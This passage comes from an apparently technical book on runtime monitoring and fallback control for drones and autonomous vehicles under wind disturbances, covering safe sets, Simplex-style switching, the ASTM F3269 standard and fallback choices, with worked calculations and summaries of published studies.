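The drone in the earlier example flies towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². Its engineers assumed that a tailwind would accelerate it by at most 1 m/s², so they expect it to stop within 10 metres. When the drone is 40 metres from the wall, the acceleration from the tailwind rises to 4 m/s², and the stopping distance grows to 25 metres. A monitor that compares this acceleration with the assumed maximum can raise an alarm at once, 1.5 seconds before the drone reaches the last point from which it can stop. A monitor that checks only the distance reacts at 10 metres, 1.5 seconds too late to prevent the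 crash.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) make the same point in *ModelPlex* with a water tank. If a monitor sounds the alarm only once the water passes the maximum level, the tank has already overflowed.

Monitoring assumptions has drawbacks too. An assumption monitor raises an alarm in strong wind over an empty field, although nothing is in danger, and it can check only assumptions that someone has written down. A distance monitor needs no list of causes, so it also responds when a worn propeller or a fire hose pushes the drone towards the wall. A drone therefore benefits from both. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports how 34 practitioners monitor their systems. Checks on the values and ranges of variables, which can include a wind limit, made up 29 percent of the answers, and checks on requirements made up 21 percent.

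An early alarm helps only if the system still has room to act. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) simulated a delivery robot that assumes oncoming obstacles move at no more than 0.2 m/s. A monitor measured the speed of obstacles within a set radius, and the robot braked if one exceeded that limit. This prevented some collisions that the design-time proof did not cover, but others still happened when an obstacle moved much faster than assumed. If the radius was too small, the robot collided even with obstacles that stayed within the limit.

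### A safe set built on a learned bound

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues combined a computed safety guarantee with an in-flight check of whether it was still valid. To their knowledge, nobody working on reachability analysis had done this before.

Their quadrotor learned by trial and error to follow a path up and down in a room, without touching the floor or a ceiling limit at 2.8 metres. Its vertical acceleration is

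dv/dt = k u + g + k₀ + d(x)

where u is the thrust command, k and k₀ are constants measured on the ground, and g is gravity. The state x consists of height and vertical speed, and d(x) is everything the model leaves out.

A Gaussian process estimates d(x) from the residuals. It treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values at any set of states follow a joint normal (bell-curve) distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the values at two states are related, so a measurement at one height changes the estimate a lot at nearby heights and hardly at all further away. The process gives a mean and a standard deviation for every state, and the standard deviation is small where the drone has flown often and large where it has not flown.

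The disturbance bound at each state is then

mean ± z × standard deviation

with z chosen so that the disturbance lies inside with probability p. For p = 0.95, z is 1.96.

Next, the software calculates the safe set as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent, who may choose any disturbance within the bound. The safety function V(x) is the smallest clearance the drone would ever have if both played perfectly, and the safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. For a drone that descends at speed v from height h and can brake at a rate a, with a largest downward disturbance D, the clearance from the floor is

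V = h − v² / (2(a − D))

With h = 0.8 m, v = 2 m/s, a = 6 m/s² and D = 2 m/s², V is 0.3 metres. If the disturbance is actually 4 m/s², the drone needs 1 metre to stop, so it hits the floor from a state the calculation classed as safe.

The learning controller can issue any command while V is positive. At the edge of the set, a safe controller takes over and issues the command that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance within the bound.

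### How the confidence falls from 95 to 47 percent

Recalculating the safe set took about two seconds for this small problem, and Fisac and colleagues expect minutes for some others. Between recalculations, the software keeps the bound fixed and updates only λ, the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within it:

λ = Φ((upper limit − m) / s) − Φ((lower limit − m) / s)

Here m and s are the latest mean and standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Right after a recalculation, λ equals p.

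Suppose the first estimate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², so the 95 percent bound is ±1.96. The drone then measures a disturbance of 2.67 m/s² with a noise of 0.58. The noise variance is a third of the estimate's variance, so the measurement counts three times as much as the old mean. The new mean is 2 and the new standard deviation 0.5, which gives

λ = Φ(−0.08) − Φ(−7.92) ≈ 0.47.

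The learning controller keeps control only while V is positive and λ is above a threshold of 0.8. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

At this standard deviation, the override would have started once the mean passed 1.54, well inside the bound. In their flights, Fisac and colleagues simplified the calculation by keeping the old, larger standard deviation. In this example, that would start the override at a mean of about 1.1, so the simplification made the drone more cautious.

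### The global guarantee and the local one

All the states with the same value of V form a surface, like a contour line on a map. The safe controller can keep the drone from ever crossing a surface if the disturbance stays within the bound at every point on it, so the bound only has to hold on one surface between the drone and failure. The global confidence γ is the probability that it holds on at least one. If the drone switches to its safe controller when γ falls to a threshold, its probability of staying safe forever is at least that threshold under the Gaussian process model.

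Calculating γ requires the probability that the bound holds at many points at once, and the numerical methods that Fisac and colleagues considered can handle only about 25 points. Requiring the bound to hold at every point is also much stricter than requiring it to hold at one. If the bound held with 95 percent probability at each of 25 unrelated points, the probability of it holding at all of them would be only 28 percent. Neighbouring points are closely related, so the real probability is higher, but still lower than for a single point.

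The local confidence λ is a lower bound on the probability that the safe controller keeps V from falling at the drone's current state. The guarantee does not extend to the next second. Fisac and colleagues flew only this local version, which is quick to compute and which they describe as a best-effort approach.

### The fan experiment

In one flight, the software learned a new bound from only 10 seconds of data, and the safe set was too permissive. The measured disturbances soon neared the edge of the bound, and λ dropped. The safe controller kept the drone away from the ground until a better bound, learned from 20 seconds of data, replaced the first. The check therefore also protects a drone when a bound is based on too little data.

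The fan test used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so the wind was strongest near the ground. As the drone tried to hold its position, its vertical motion changed in a way the model did not include.

The drone struck the ground repeatedly without the check. When the check was running, λ fell as the drone neared the floor, and the safe controller took over. The drone then stayed out of the windy region for the rest of the flight, even when its planned path led back there.

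The contrast is clear, but Fisac and colleagues show only one flight of each kind and give no detection delay or false-alarm rate. Retreating worked because the air was calmer higher up, and a gust that filled a whole street would leave no calmer air to retreat to. The safe controller had also been designed for the bound that had just failed. Like the theorem behind Neural Barriers, the theory assumes that the disturbance depends only on the drone's state, but a fan that starts in mid-flight violates that assumption. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time to the Gaussian process so that old measurements count for less.

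A more recent system updates its safety function instead of retreating. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), a quadcopter that initially assumed no wind entered a narrow passage containing a fan. It updated its safety function once it detected the airflow, and got through in 9 of 10 attempts. The fan consistently pushed a version without updates into the obstacle. The researchers simulated the airflow sensor, so the experiment tested the response to a failed assumption but not the ability to detect one.

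### Checking a flight against a proved model

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method starts from a mathematical proof that a model of the system is safe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that such a proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. ModelPlex uses the proved model to derive monitors that check the model's adequacy during operation, and it proves that these monitors are correct.

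Suppose the water tank holds 10 litres and contains 9.5, and the controller makes a new decision at least once a second. The proof then permits an inflow of at most (10 − 9.5) / 1 = 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valve. It rejects a command of 0.8 litres per second and substitutes a safe one.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements. After one second at 0.4 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.9 litres. A reading of 10.1 reveals a flow that the model leaves out, but the tank has already overflowed.
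- The prediction monitor allows for a bounded error in advance. If the real inflow may exceed the command by 0.2 litres per second, a command of 0.4 could bring the tank to 10.1 litres, so the monitor rejects it.

For a drone, the permitted error is a disturbance bound. Suppose the controller commands 0.5 m/s towards a wall and the design assumes that wind changes this speed by at most 0.5 m/s. The drone should then move between 0 and 10 cm towards the wall in a tenth of a second. If it moves 12 cm, the bound has failed, but the drone can detect this only if its sensors are accurate to about a centimetre. A satellite fix with an error of 30 cm is too inaccurate for this check.

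*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that cannot measure everything. It also identifies violations that a fallback can undo because they have no lasting physical effect. For example, software can discard a bad command before it reaches the motors, but it cannot undo the physical effect of a gust.

Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if reality can differ from the model without limit. ModelPlex therefore replaces the assumption that the model is right with the weaker assumption that its error stays within a bound chosen at design time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a monitor cannot check every property engineers have verified, and that its verdict is only as reliable as its input data.

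*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the limits of a system's operating conditions do not always match those of the data used to train its learned components. For example, O'Connell and colleagues trained Neural-Fly in winds up to 6.1 m/s, so an alarm set at 8 m/s would not go off when the wind first exceeded the network's training range.

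In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) describe building monitors for hazardous situations and system faults into electric multi-rotor aircraft from the German manufacturer Volocopter. Because the aircraft's safety depends on these monitors, their development must follow strict aeronautical standards.

### Missions that fail without anyone noticing

Wind can ruin a mission without endangering the drone. In *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*, Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues give the example of a drone that photographs an area cell by cell to find a missing person. If the drone leans too far while taking a picture, the picture misses part of the cell, and the searchers may wrongly conclude that nobody is there. Zudaire and colleagues call this a silent mission failure.

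Their monitor checks that, while the drone takes each picture, it is within a metre of its target position, more than 8 metres up and tilted by less than 3 degrees in roll and pitch. By the balance of forces, a 3-degree tilt offsets a wind force of only 5 percent of the drone's weight. For the 2.59 kg quadrotor that Al Tasim and Sun simulate, a steady wind of about 7.6 m/s produces that force. In real flights over 116 cells, a small onboard computer recorded violations so that searchers would know which cells to check again.

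Zudaire and colleagues used a monitor to predict when a fixed-wing drone's design assumptions would fail. The drone's planner assumes a constant turning radius, which requires a roughly constant ground speed. The monitor simulates the rest of the route in the current wind and adjusts the airspeed between 15 and 30 m/s to keep the ground speed near 21 m/s. Within those limits, it can fully compensate for a headwind of up to 9 m/s or a tailwind of up to 6 m/s.

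In a simulated patrol with steadily rising wind, the monitor predicted that the drone would miss a target by more than 100 metres. The software recalculated the path until it found one that reached the target. When the wind later became too strong, the software sent the drone home. The monitor gave an earlier warning than a check on the current wind could, because it calculated how the wind would affect the rest of the route.

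### From monitor readings to a risk estimate

A drone or car may have a dozen monitors, and several weak warnings together can matter more than one strong one. ReSonAte combines them into a single collision rate. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, start from a bow-tie diagram, which shows how threats lead to a loss of control and then to an accident, and which barriers can stop the sequence at each stage. The accident rate is

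threat rate × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each barrier works under current conditions.

Suppose a car meets a slow vehicle once a minute, its main controller avoids a collision 90 percent of the time, and its emergency brake prevents one in 80 percent of the remaining cases. The collision rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per minute. If a monitor detects that the cameras are blurred, and the controller avoids a collision only half the time when they are, the rate rises to 0.1 per minute.

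Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barrier probabilities from simulated drives and tested the method on 608 simulated scenes with varying weather and camera faults. The estimated rates fitted the collisions far better than a constant rate did, even though that constant was the average from the same scenes. Above one collision per minute, the estimates tended to be too high. The scenes averaged 0.83 collisions per minute, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method works for systems that crash once in a million trips. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that their random sampling would rarely find the combinations of faults behind such accidents.

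The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that fed it were much slower and lengthened each control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 10 m/s travels about two metres further during the longer cycle.

The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently under given conditions. At Docklands, the same wind was too strong for the drones' position control and made the exclusion zone too small. A risk estimate that left wind out of its conditions would have treated these failures as independent and been far too low.

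### False alarms and late alarms

Every monitor needs a threshold, and a stricter one catches more real failures but interrupts more safe flights. The table applies the λ check to the earlier bound of ±1.96 m/s², assuming that the estimated mean varies around the true disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Threshold for λ | Override starts at a mean of | False alarms when the disturbance is 1 m/s² | Missed alarms when it is 3 m/s² |
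|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.32 | 26% | 0.04% |
| 0.8 | 1.54 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 3% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 2.38 | 0.3% | 11% |

These figures are for a single estimate. If the disturbance is 3 m/s² in one estimate out of a thousand and 1 m/s² in the rest, a threshold of 0.8 produces about 140 false alarms for every real one. That many false alarms may be acceptable when an override only lifts the drone away from the floor briefly, as in the flights of Fisac and colleagues, but would be intolerable if every alarm ended the flight.

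Engineers can also choose a larger p, which widens the bound and makes overrides rarer, at the price of a smaller safe set.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and the monitor runs 100 independent checks a second, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-minute flight is about 6 percent. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a method that limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts. The method works like a series of bets against the assumption.

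Suppose engineers assume that each second's wind reading has at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding 8 m/s, whatever the earlier readings were. The monitor starts with one unit of play money. It multiplies the money by 5 if the reading exceeds 8 m/s and by 5/9 if it does not. When the chance is exactly 10 percent, the expected factor is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1

so the monitor cannot expect to make money while the assumption holds. A theorem called Ville's inequality then gives a limit for the whole flight: the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm at 100 units therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 1 percent.

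| Permitted false-alarm probability | Money needed | Readings needed if all exceed 8 m/s | Readings needed if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | about 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 3 | about 9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | about 14 |

A calm start delays the alarm. After a minute with no reading above 8 m/s, this monitor's score is so low that it needs 25 high readings in a row to reach the alarm threshold of 100. Resetting the score to 1 every minute would fix this, but the 1 percent limit on false alarms would then apply to each minute instead of the whole flight. Real gusts also cluster, so one high reading makes the next more likely. The assumption has to allow for this, or ordinary gusty weather will trigger the alarm.

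*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of models and any monitor with a guaranteed false-alarm limit, there is a betting monitor with the same limit that raises its alarm no later. Engineers still have to find the right bets, and the speed of detection depends on which bets they choose.

Delay has a simple upper limit under strict conditions. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) derives it for monitors of robot software, but the same sum applies to a wind monitor:

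delay ≤ confirmation window + gap between samples + reporting time

With a window of 0.3 seconds, a gap of 0.1 seconds and a reporting time of 0.05 seconds, the alarm comes within 0.45 seconds. The drone that was 40 metres from the wall then has at least 1.05 of its 1.5 seconds left, minus any delay in the wind estimate.

The limit holds only if the violation lasts through the whole window and the monitor receives complete data. A 0.2-second gust could pass without an alarm, and if a reading never arrives, the delay has no upper limit. Engineers still use confirmation windows because they prevent many false alarms. In one of their simulated missions, Zudaire and colleagues made the monitor wait several time steps before reporting that the drone would miss its target, to give the speed controller a chance to correct the error first.

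### Telling wind from interference

Deliberate interference with the drone's sensors can also cause a difference between predicted and measured motion. If engineers make a detector less sensitive so that gusts no longer trigger it, it also becomes worse at detecting this interference.

An independent measurement helps to distinguish wind from a false position reading, because wind moves the drone itself, whereas a false reading can appear without any matching movement. Investigators ruled out spoofing at Docklands by comparing the recorded positions with camera footage. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates a small drone's risk of entering a no-fly zone during flight, while allowing for possible bias in some position readings.

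## Switching to a fallback and ending the flight safely

When a monitor raises an alarm, something safer has to take control, sometimes within seconds. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches an unproven controller that a filter or fallback can override.

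### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known form of runtime assurance with a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which *ASTM F3269* by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues dates to 1998. The architecture has three parts.

- The main controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network or a bought-in autopilot, and in the F-16 it was the pilot.
- The fallback controller is slower or more limited, but engineers have shown in advance that it keeps the vehicle safe under stated conditions.
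- The decision module checks the vehicle's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller is in charge.

A safety filter adjusts individual commands, whereas Simplex switches from the main controller to a fallback. The safety proof covers only the fallback and the decision module. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore replace the main controller, or make it much more complex, without repeating the proof.

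The decision module has to distinguish states that are merely allowed from states that are recoverable. A state is recoverable only if the fallback, starting from there, can avoid failure forever. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no brake can stop the car in time.

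### Predicting the next two intervals

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, present a programming framework that builds the decision module automatically. The module runs once every Δ seconds, and while the main controller is in charge it does the following:

1. It reads the current state.
2. It works out every state the vehicle could reach within 2Δ, whatever commands the main controller might give.
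3. If all of those states are recoverable, the main controller keeps control.
4. If any of them is not, the fallback takes over.

The look-ahead covers two intervals because two delays are possible. After a successful check, the next one may be Δ away. If that check fails, the fallback may need up to another Δ to issue its first command. The vehicle is still in a recoverable state when the fallback issues that command, because the successful check covered both delays.

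The drone in the earlier example flies towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², while a tailwind adds up to D to its acceleration towards the wall. In the worst case, the drone accelerates towards the wall at 6 + D for the next 2Δ under the main controller, and the fallback then has to stop it from its new speed. The table shows how far from the wall the module must switch to the fallback.

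| Time between checks, Δ | Switch at, if D = 1 m/s² | Switch at, if D = 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Instant switching | 10 m | 25 m |
| 0.05 s | 12.5 m | 31 m |
| 0.1 s | 15 m | 38 m |
| 0.25 s | 24 m | 63 m |
| 0.5 s | 42 m | 115 m |

With slow checks and a high disturbance bound, the fallback would be in charge along most of a street. Engineers can reduce these distances by proving limits on the main controller's behaviour. If they prove that it never exceeds 10 m/s, for example, the module with half-second checks and D = 1 can wait until 20 metres to switch, instead of 42. The safety proof then depends on the main controller, so engineers have to check it again after every update to that controller.

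The fallback returns control only when the vehicle is far enough inside the recoverable set that no command could take it out within 2Δ. Without this gap between the two thresholds, control could switch back and forth at every check.

### What SOTER's crashes reveal about timing

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone patrolling a model city, both in simulation and with a real aircraft. They assumed that there was no wind and that the drone knew the position of every obstacle. With the main controller alone, the drone finished a circuit in 10 seconds but sometimes hit obstacles. A circuit took 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between the two.

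They then simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 kilometres. The main controllers flew the drone more than 96 percent of the time. The fallbacks took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. If the 34 crashes are in addition to the 109 successes, the system failed in about a quarter of emergencies.

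The proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, and the ordinary operating system did not guarantee this. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which does guarantee it, would prevent such crashes. A longer Δ would also leave more time, but the drone would switch to the fallback earlier. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which applies the framework to widely used robot software, describes this effect: the further the module looks ahead along the drone's planned route, the further the drone stays from the walls.

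### The search for a better switching rule

Many systems use a simpler rule than SOTER's. They predict the path under the main controller and switch if it enters a forbidden region. With a look-ahead of 0.2 seconds, this rule would let the drone in the example get within about 2 metres of the wall before switching, and it would hit the wall at almost 9 m/s. Looking further ahead helps in this case, but *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that no fixed look-ahead is enough for every system, because failure can become unavoidable long before it happens.

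Switching to the fallback at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can be too cautious. Suppose the main controller can swerve through a gap in a wall, but the fallback can only brake. Near the gap, the fallback could no longer stop in time, so this rule prevents the manoeuvre even if the main controller would complete it safely.

Miller and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to find the switching rule. The software receives one point for each time step in which the main controller is in charge, and a large penalty if the vehicle enters a forbidden state. The penalty has to outweigh all the points the software could receive. For runs of 400 steps with their settings, their formula gives a penalty of about 1,500 points.

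They compared the learned rule with a rule based on reachability analysis in 100 random simulations of each task. The table shows what share of the time the main controller was in charge.

| Task | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle following a circling leader | 57% | 7% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft following a leader among buildings | 89% | 48% |
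| Four vehicles following a leader | 47% | 54% |

Neither rule led to a collision in these runs, so the rule of three puts the failure rate for each task below about 3 percent. The learned rule was also much faster. In the aircraft task, it made each decision in under 4 milliseconds, compared with almost 200 for the reachability rule.

They prove that the best possible rule under this scoring is safe whenever a safe rule exists. A trained network only approximates that rule, so the evidence for its safety comes from the simulations.

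In a smaller set of car-following runs, the reachability rule allowed a violation in one of three variants. Miller and colleagues attribute the violation to looking ahead only to the forbidden region. That explanation does not fit, because car-following was the one task where they calculated and used the recoverable set. The following car may have started outside that set, where no switching rule guarantees safety.

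### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM has turned the Simplex idea into a standard for aircraft, F3269. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, lets developers use software that they cannot certify in the usual way, provided certified components can override it. These components check incoming data, monitor behaviour, switch between controllers and carry out the recovery.

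Developers must work out the conditions that the arrangement covers:

coverage = (conditions in which at least one fallback works) ∩ (conditions in which at least one monitor works)

Suppose a drone can hold its position in wind up to 10 m/s and land safely in wind up to 12 m/s, and its monitor is reliable up to 15 m/s. This arrangement covers wind up to 12 m/s. If the monitor were reliable only up to 11 m/s, coverage would end there. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that developers must close any gap in coverage with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid operation in those conditions.

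ASTM also requires developers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to make sure the switch does not jolt the aircraft. It recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate and designing the system to avoid frequent switching. It warns developers not to use a fallback as an excuse for a poor main controller.

The standard does not address operation outside the coverage, and developers must prevent it. They can do this for altitude or location, which the aircraft controls, but less easily for wind, which can rise after take-off.

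### When the switch works and the fallback does not

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail its mission, for instance by running out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds a check for mission failure to a simulated car on a motorway. The car has to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and finish within a fuel budget. Before carrying out a command, the software predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if it would leave the car unable to complete the mission safely. The fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

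Tsai and Hariri inserted faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint, into 108 runs with each method. The car completed 44 percent of its missions both without any runtime assurance and with a Simplex system that checked only driving safety. It completed 73 percent with the mission check.

When the system predicted too few steps ahead, the car completed fewer missions and the fallback intervened more often. With a one-step prediction, the car completed 52 percent of missions and the fallback intervened about 17 times per run. With four steps, the car completed 72 percent and the fallback intervened about five times. Predicting eight steps ahead raised the completion rate by only one more percentage point.

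Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed runs. The fallback started in all of them but could not rescue the mission, and detection was late or missing in only nine. Slowing down in its lane does not get a car back to a checkpoint it is about to miss, so a fallback that could plan a new route would have helped more than a better monitor.

### A drone's last resorts in wind

A drone usually has several fallbacks, which its designers can order from mildest to most drastic: slow down, hold position, return, land at once, cut the power or open a parachute. Wind affects each one differently.

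Slowing down shortens a drone's stopping distance, but it can also increase the wind force on the drone. When a drone flies downwind at 10 m/s in a 12 m/s wind, the air moves past it at only 2 m/s. If it stops, the air moves past it at 12 m/s, and the force is 36 times as large. Slowing down, the mildest fallback, can therefore push a drone to its thrust limit when it is flying with a strong wind.

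A drone can no longer hold its position once it reaches its limit on thrust or tilt, as happened at Docklands. A drone that can hold against winds of up to 13 m/s drifts at about 3 m/s in a 16 m/s wind, or 180 metres a minute.

Returning depends on the battery. If a drone can fly for a time T at an airspeed v, and has to come back against a wind w, the furthest it can safely go downwind is

R = T (v² − w²) / (2v)

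With 20 minutes of charge and an airspeed of 15 m/s, R is 9 km in still air, 8 km in a 5 m/s wind and 5 km in a 10 m/s wind. If the drone flies 8 km downwind in a 5 m/s wind, it has just enough charge to return. If the wind then rises to 10 m/s, the drone's ground speed on the way back is only 5 m/s, and its remaining 800 seconds of charge will take it only halfway home. Flying faster would raise its ground speed but also use the charge faster. A budget check like that of Tsai and Hariri, repeated with the latest wind estimate, would reveal the problem while the drone could still choose a landing site.

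Landing at once needs less charge. SOTER's battery module starts a landing when the following condition holds:

charge left − most the drone could use in 2Δ < charge needed to land from its greatest height

Before the flight, Desai and colleagues calculate the reserve the drone needs to land, assuming no wind. In strong wind the rotors have to work harder throughout the descent, so this reserve may be too small. The drone may also drift and not land directly below the point where it began to descend.

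The table compares ways for a drone to reach the ground from 60 metres in a 16 m/s wind when it can hold its position only in winds up to 13 m/s. At that limit, the wind force is 0.7 times the drone's weight. The calculation assumes the same wind all the way down and a constant drag area.

| Fallback | Time to the ground | Drift | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered landing at 3 m/s | 20 s | 60 m | 4 m/s |
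| Parachute, sinking at 5 m/s | 12 s | about 190 m | 17 m/s |
| Power cut | 5 s | about 55 m | 21 m/s |

The parachute helps much less here than in calm air. It slows the fall to 5 m/s, but the drone moves sideways with the wind and hits the ground, or a person, at 17 m/s. The wind can also drag the drone along the ground after it lands. Cutting the power causes the hardest impact, but the drone lands within a smaller area. That can be the better choice if the area below is empty and a crowd stands 100 metres downwind. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a similar choice for a German cargo drone project, where the system ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a geofence, so that it never flies over a populated area.

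Trying fallbacks in a fixed order can waste time on ones that won't work in the current wind. ASTM requires a priority scheme that considers only fallbacks that are working and suit the situation, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. A drone's software should use its wind estimate when making that choice. If the drone cannot hold its position, the software should start landing without first spending 20 seconds trying to hold it.

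### A fallback proved for other conditions

The main objection to all these arrangements is that engineers also analysed the fallback under assumed conditions. If the wind exceeds the disturbance bound, the recoverable set is wrong, and the decision module may switch too late, and to a controller that can't handle the wind.

The objection is stronger for systems that switch among prepared modes. In *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested a tenth-scale racing car that a neural network steered around an empty track. When one pedestrian could appear on the track, the car crashed in 31 percent of trials. They then added a cautious mode, a stopping mode, and a manager that chose between the modes by the distance to the nearest object ahead, and the crash rate fell to zero. With three cars and two pedestrians,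 it fell from 85.5 to 0.6 percent.

These are large improvements, but designers first had to anticipate pedestrians. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that designers must know all the operating modes in advance, and they leave open how to handle a mode that nobody has seen before.

A fallback, like a distance monitor, can respond to an effect even when its cause is unknown. The racing car's stopping mode reacts to any object close ahead, so it should also work for a dog or a fallen box. It would fail if the new condition did not change the measured distance. For example, oil on the track would lengthen the braking distance while every reading looked normal. Similarly, a drone that lands whenever an unexplained force pushes it off course is not protected from an unlisted hazard at the landing site.

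Engineers can also design the fallback for worse conditions than those assumed for the main controller. In the wall example with checks every 0.1 seconds, raising the fallback's disturbance bound from 1 to 4 m/s² moves the switch from 15 to 38 metres. A stronger wind can still exceed the new bound.

Fallbacks should depend on different things. Holding, returning and landing all need working rotors and enough thrust, so one strong gust or broken propeller can affect all three. A parachute needs neither, although it can drift. Adding a fallback that works without rotors would improve safety more than adding a fourth that needs them.

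A system can make its best effort even when it can't guarantee a result. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) study software that corrects a drone's route to enforce rules. It enforces only rules that someone has written down, such as leaving a restricted zone within two steps, or reaching a landing site within ten steps once the battery is low. Earlier versions had to guarantee that they would hand control back within a fixed number of steps. No such version existed for this drone's mission, because after one correction the drone could lag behind its operator's plan indefinitely. The new version hands control back within a fixed time where it can, and otherwise picks the correction that could end the intervention soonest if the operator cooperates.

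These replies justify having a fallback, and they are most convincing for exceptions of size, where engineers can estimate how much margin they have added. None of them gives a guarantee outside the conditions the engineers analysed.

### The pilot as a fallback

A human can respond to conditions that no engineer listed, and ASTM allows a person to act as the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the safety pilot as the usual catch-all in test flights of autonomous aircraft. This reverses the arrangement in the F-16, where software took over from the pilot to save the jet.

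Koopman argues that a safety driver in a self-driving car counts as protection only if the driver is alert, has time to respond, and has a working control for taking over. The driver also needs a clear idea of how the car normally behaves to notice when it does something else. The same conditions apply to a drone pilot, who may have several aircraft to watch and cannot feel a gust.

Time is the hardest condition to meet. If a pilot needs three seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and send a command, a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 30 metres before the command is sent. With a disturbance bound of 1 m/s², the alarm has to sound 40 metres from the wall for a pilot, but only 15 metres away for software that checks ten times a second. With a bound of 4 m/s², the pilot needs 55 metres. A gust beside a building doesn't give a pilot enough time to respond, but a rising headwind on a long return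 flight may leave several minutes to pick a landing site.

It makes sense for software to handle the first seconds after an exception and for the pilot to make the slower decisions. The software can give the pilot more time by holding the drone in place, but only if the wind is weak enough for the drone to stay there. In stronger wind, the software must be able to start a landing without waiting for the pilot to respond.

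## Responding to kinds of event that nobody listed

A crane beside a delivery route exerts no force on a drone until the two collide. Before then, the drone moves as its model predicts, so the residual stays near zero and an adaptive controller has nothing to cancel. The same is true of a cable over a garden or a landing pad closed for the day. A better estimate of the disturbance would not help in these cases, because the drone has to work out what the object is and how it affects the flight.

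In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) call such problems semantic failure modes. Their example is a landing zone covered in burning debris, where a quadrotor with perfect controls could still land.

*Expecting the Unexpected* defines two ways in which an object or event can be unexpected for a system. The system may have no category for it, as with a drone whose software contains nothing about fire hoses. Or the category may exist but the software cannot match the object to it, as with a folded crane that looks nothing like the cranes in the training images. Software that can store only objects of known classes may misclassify such an object or drop it. Marron and colleagues suggest recording objects by their properties, so that a drone can keep clear of something it has recorded only as "tall, thin, fixed and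 not on the map".

### Principles for a first encounter

Marron and colleagues want a system to respond properly the first time it meets something new. Suppose a drone bringing medicine to a clinic finds a large inflatable tent on the landing pad. Their principles would apply as follows.

- High-level rules: the designers include a rule such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", and define separately how this machine slows down. The drone stops above the tent and hovers.
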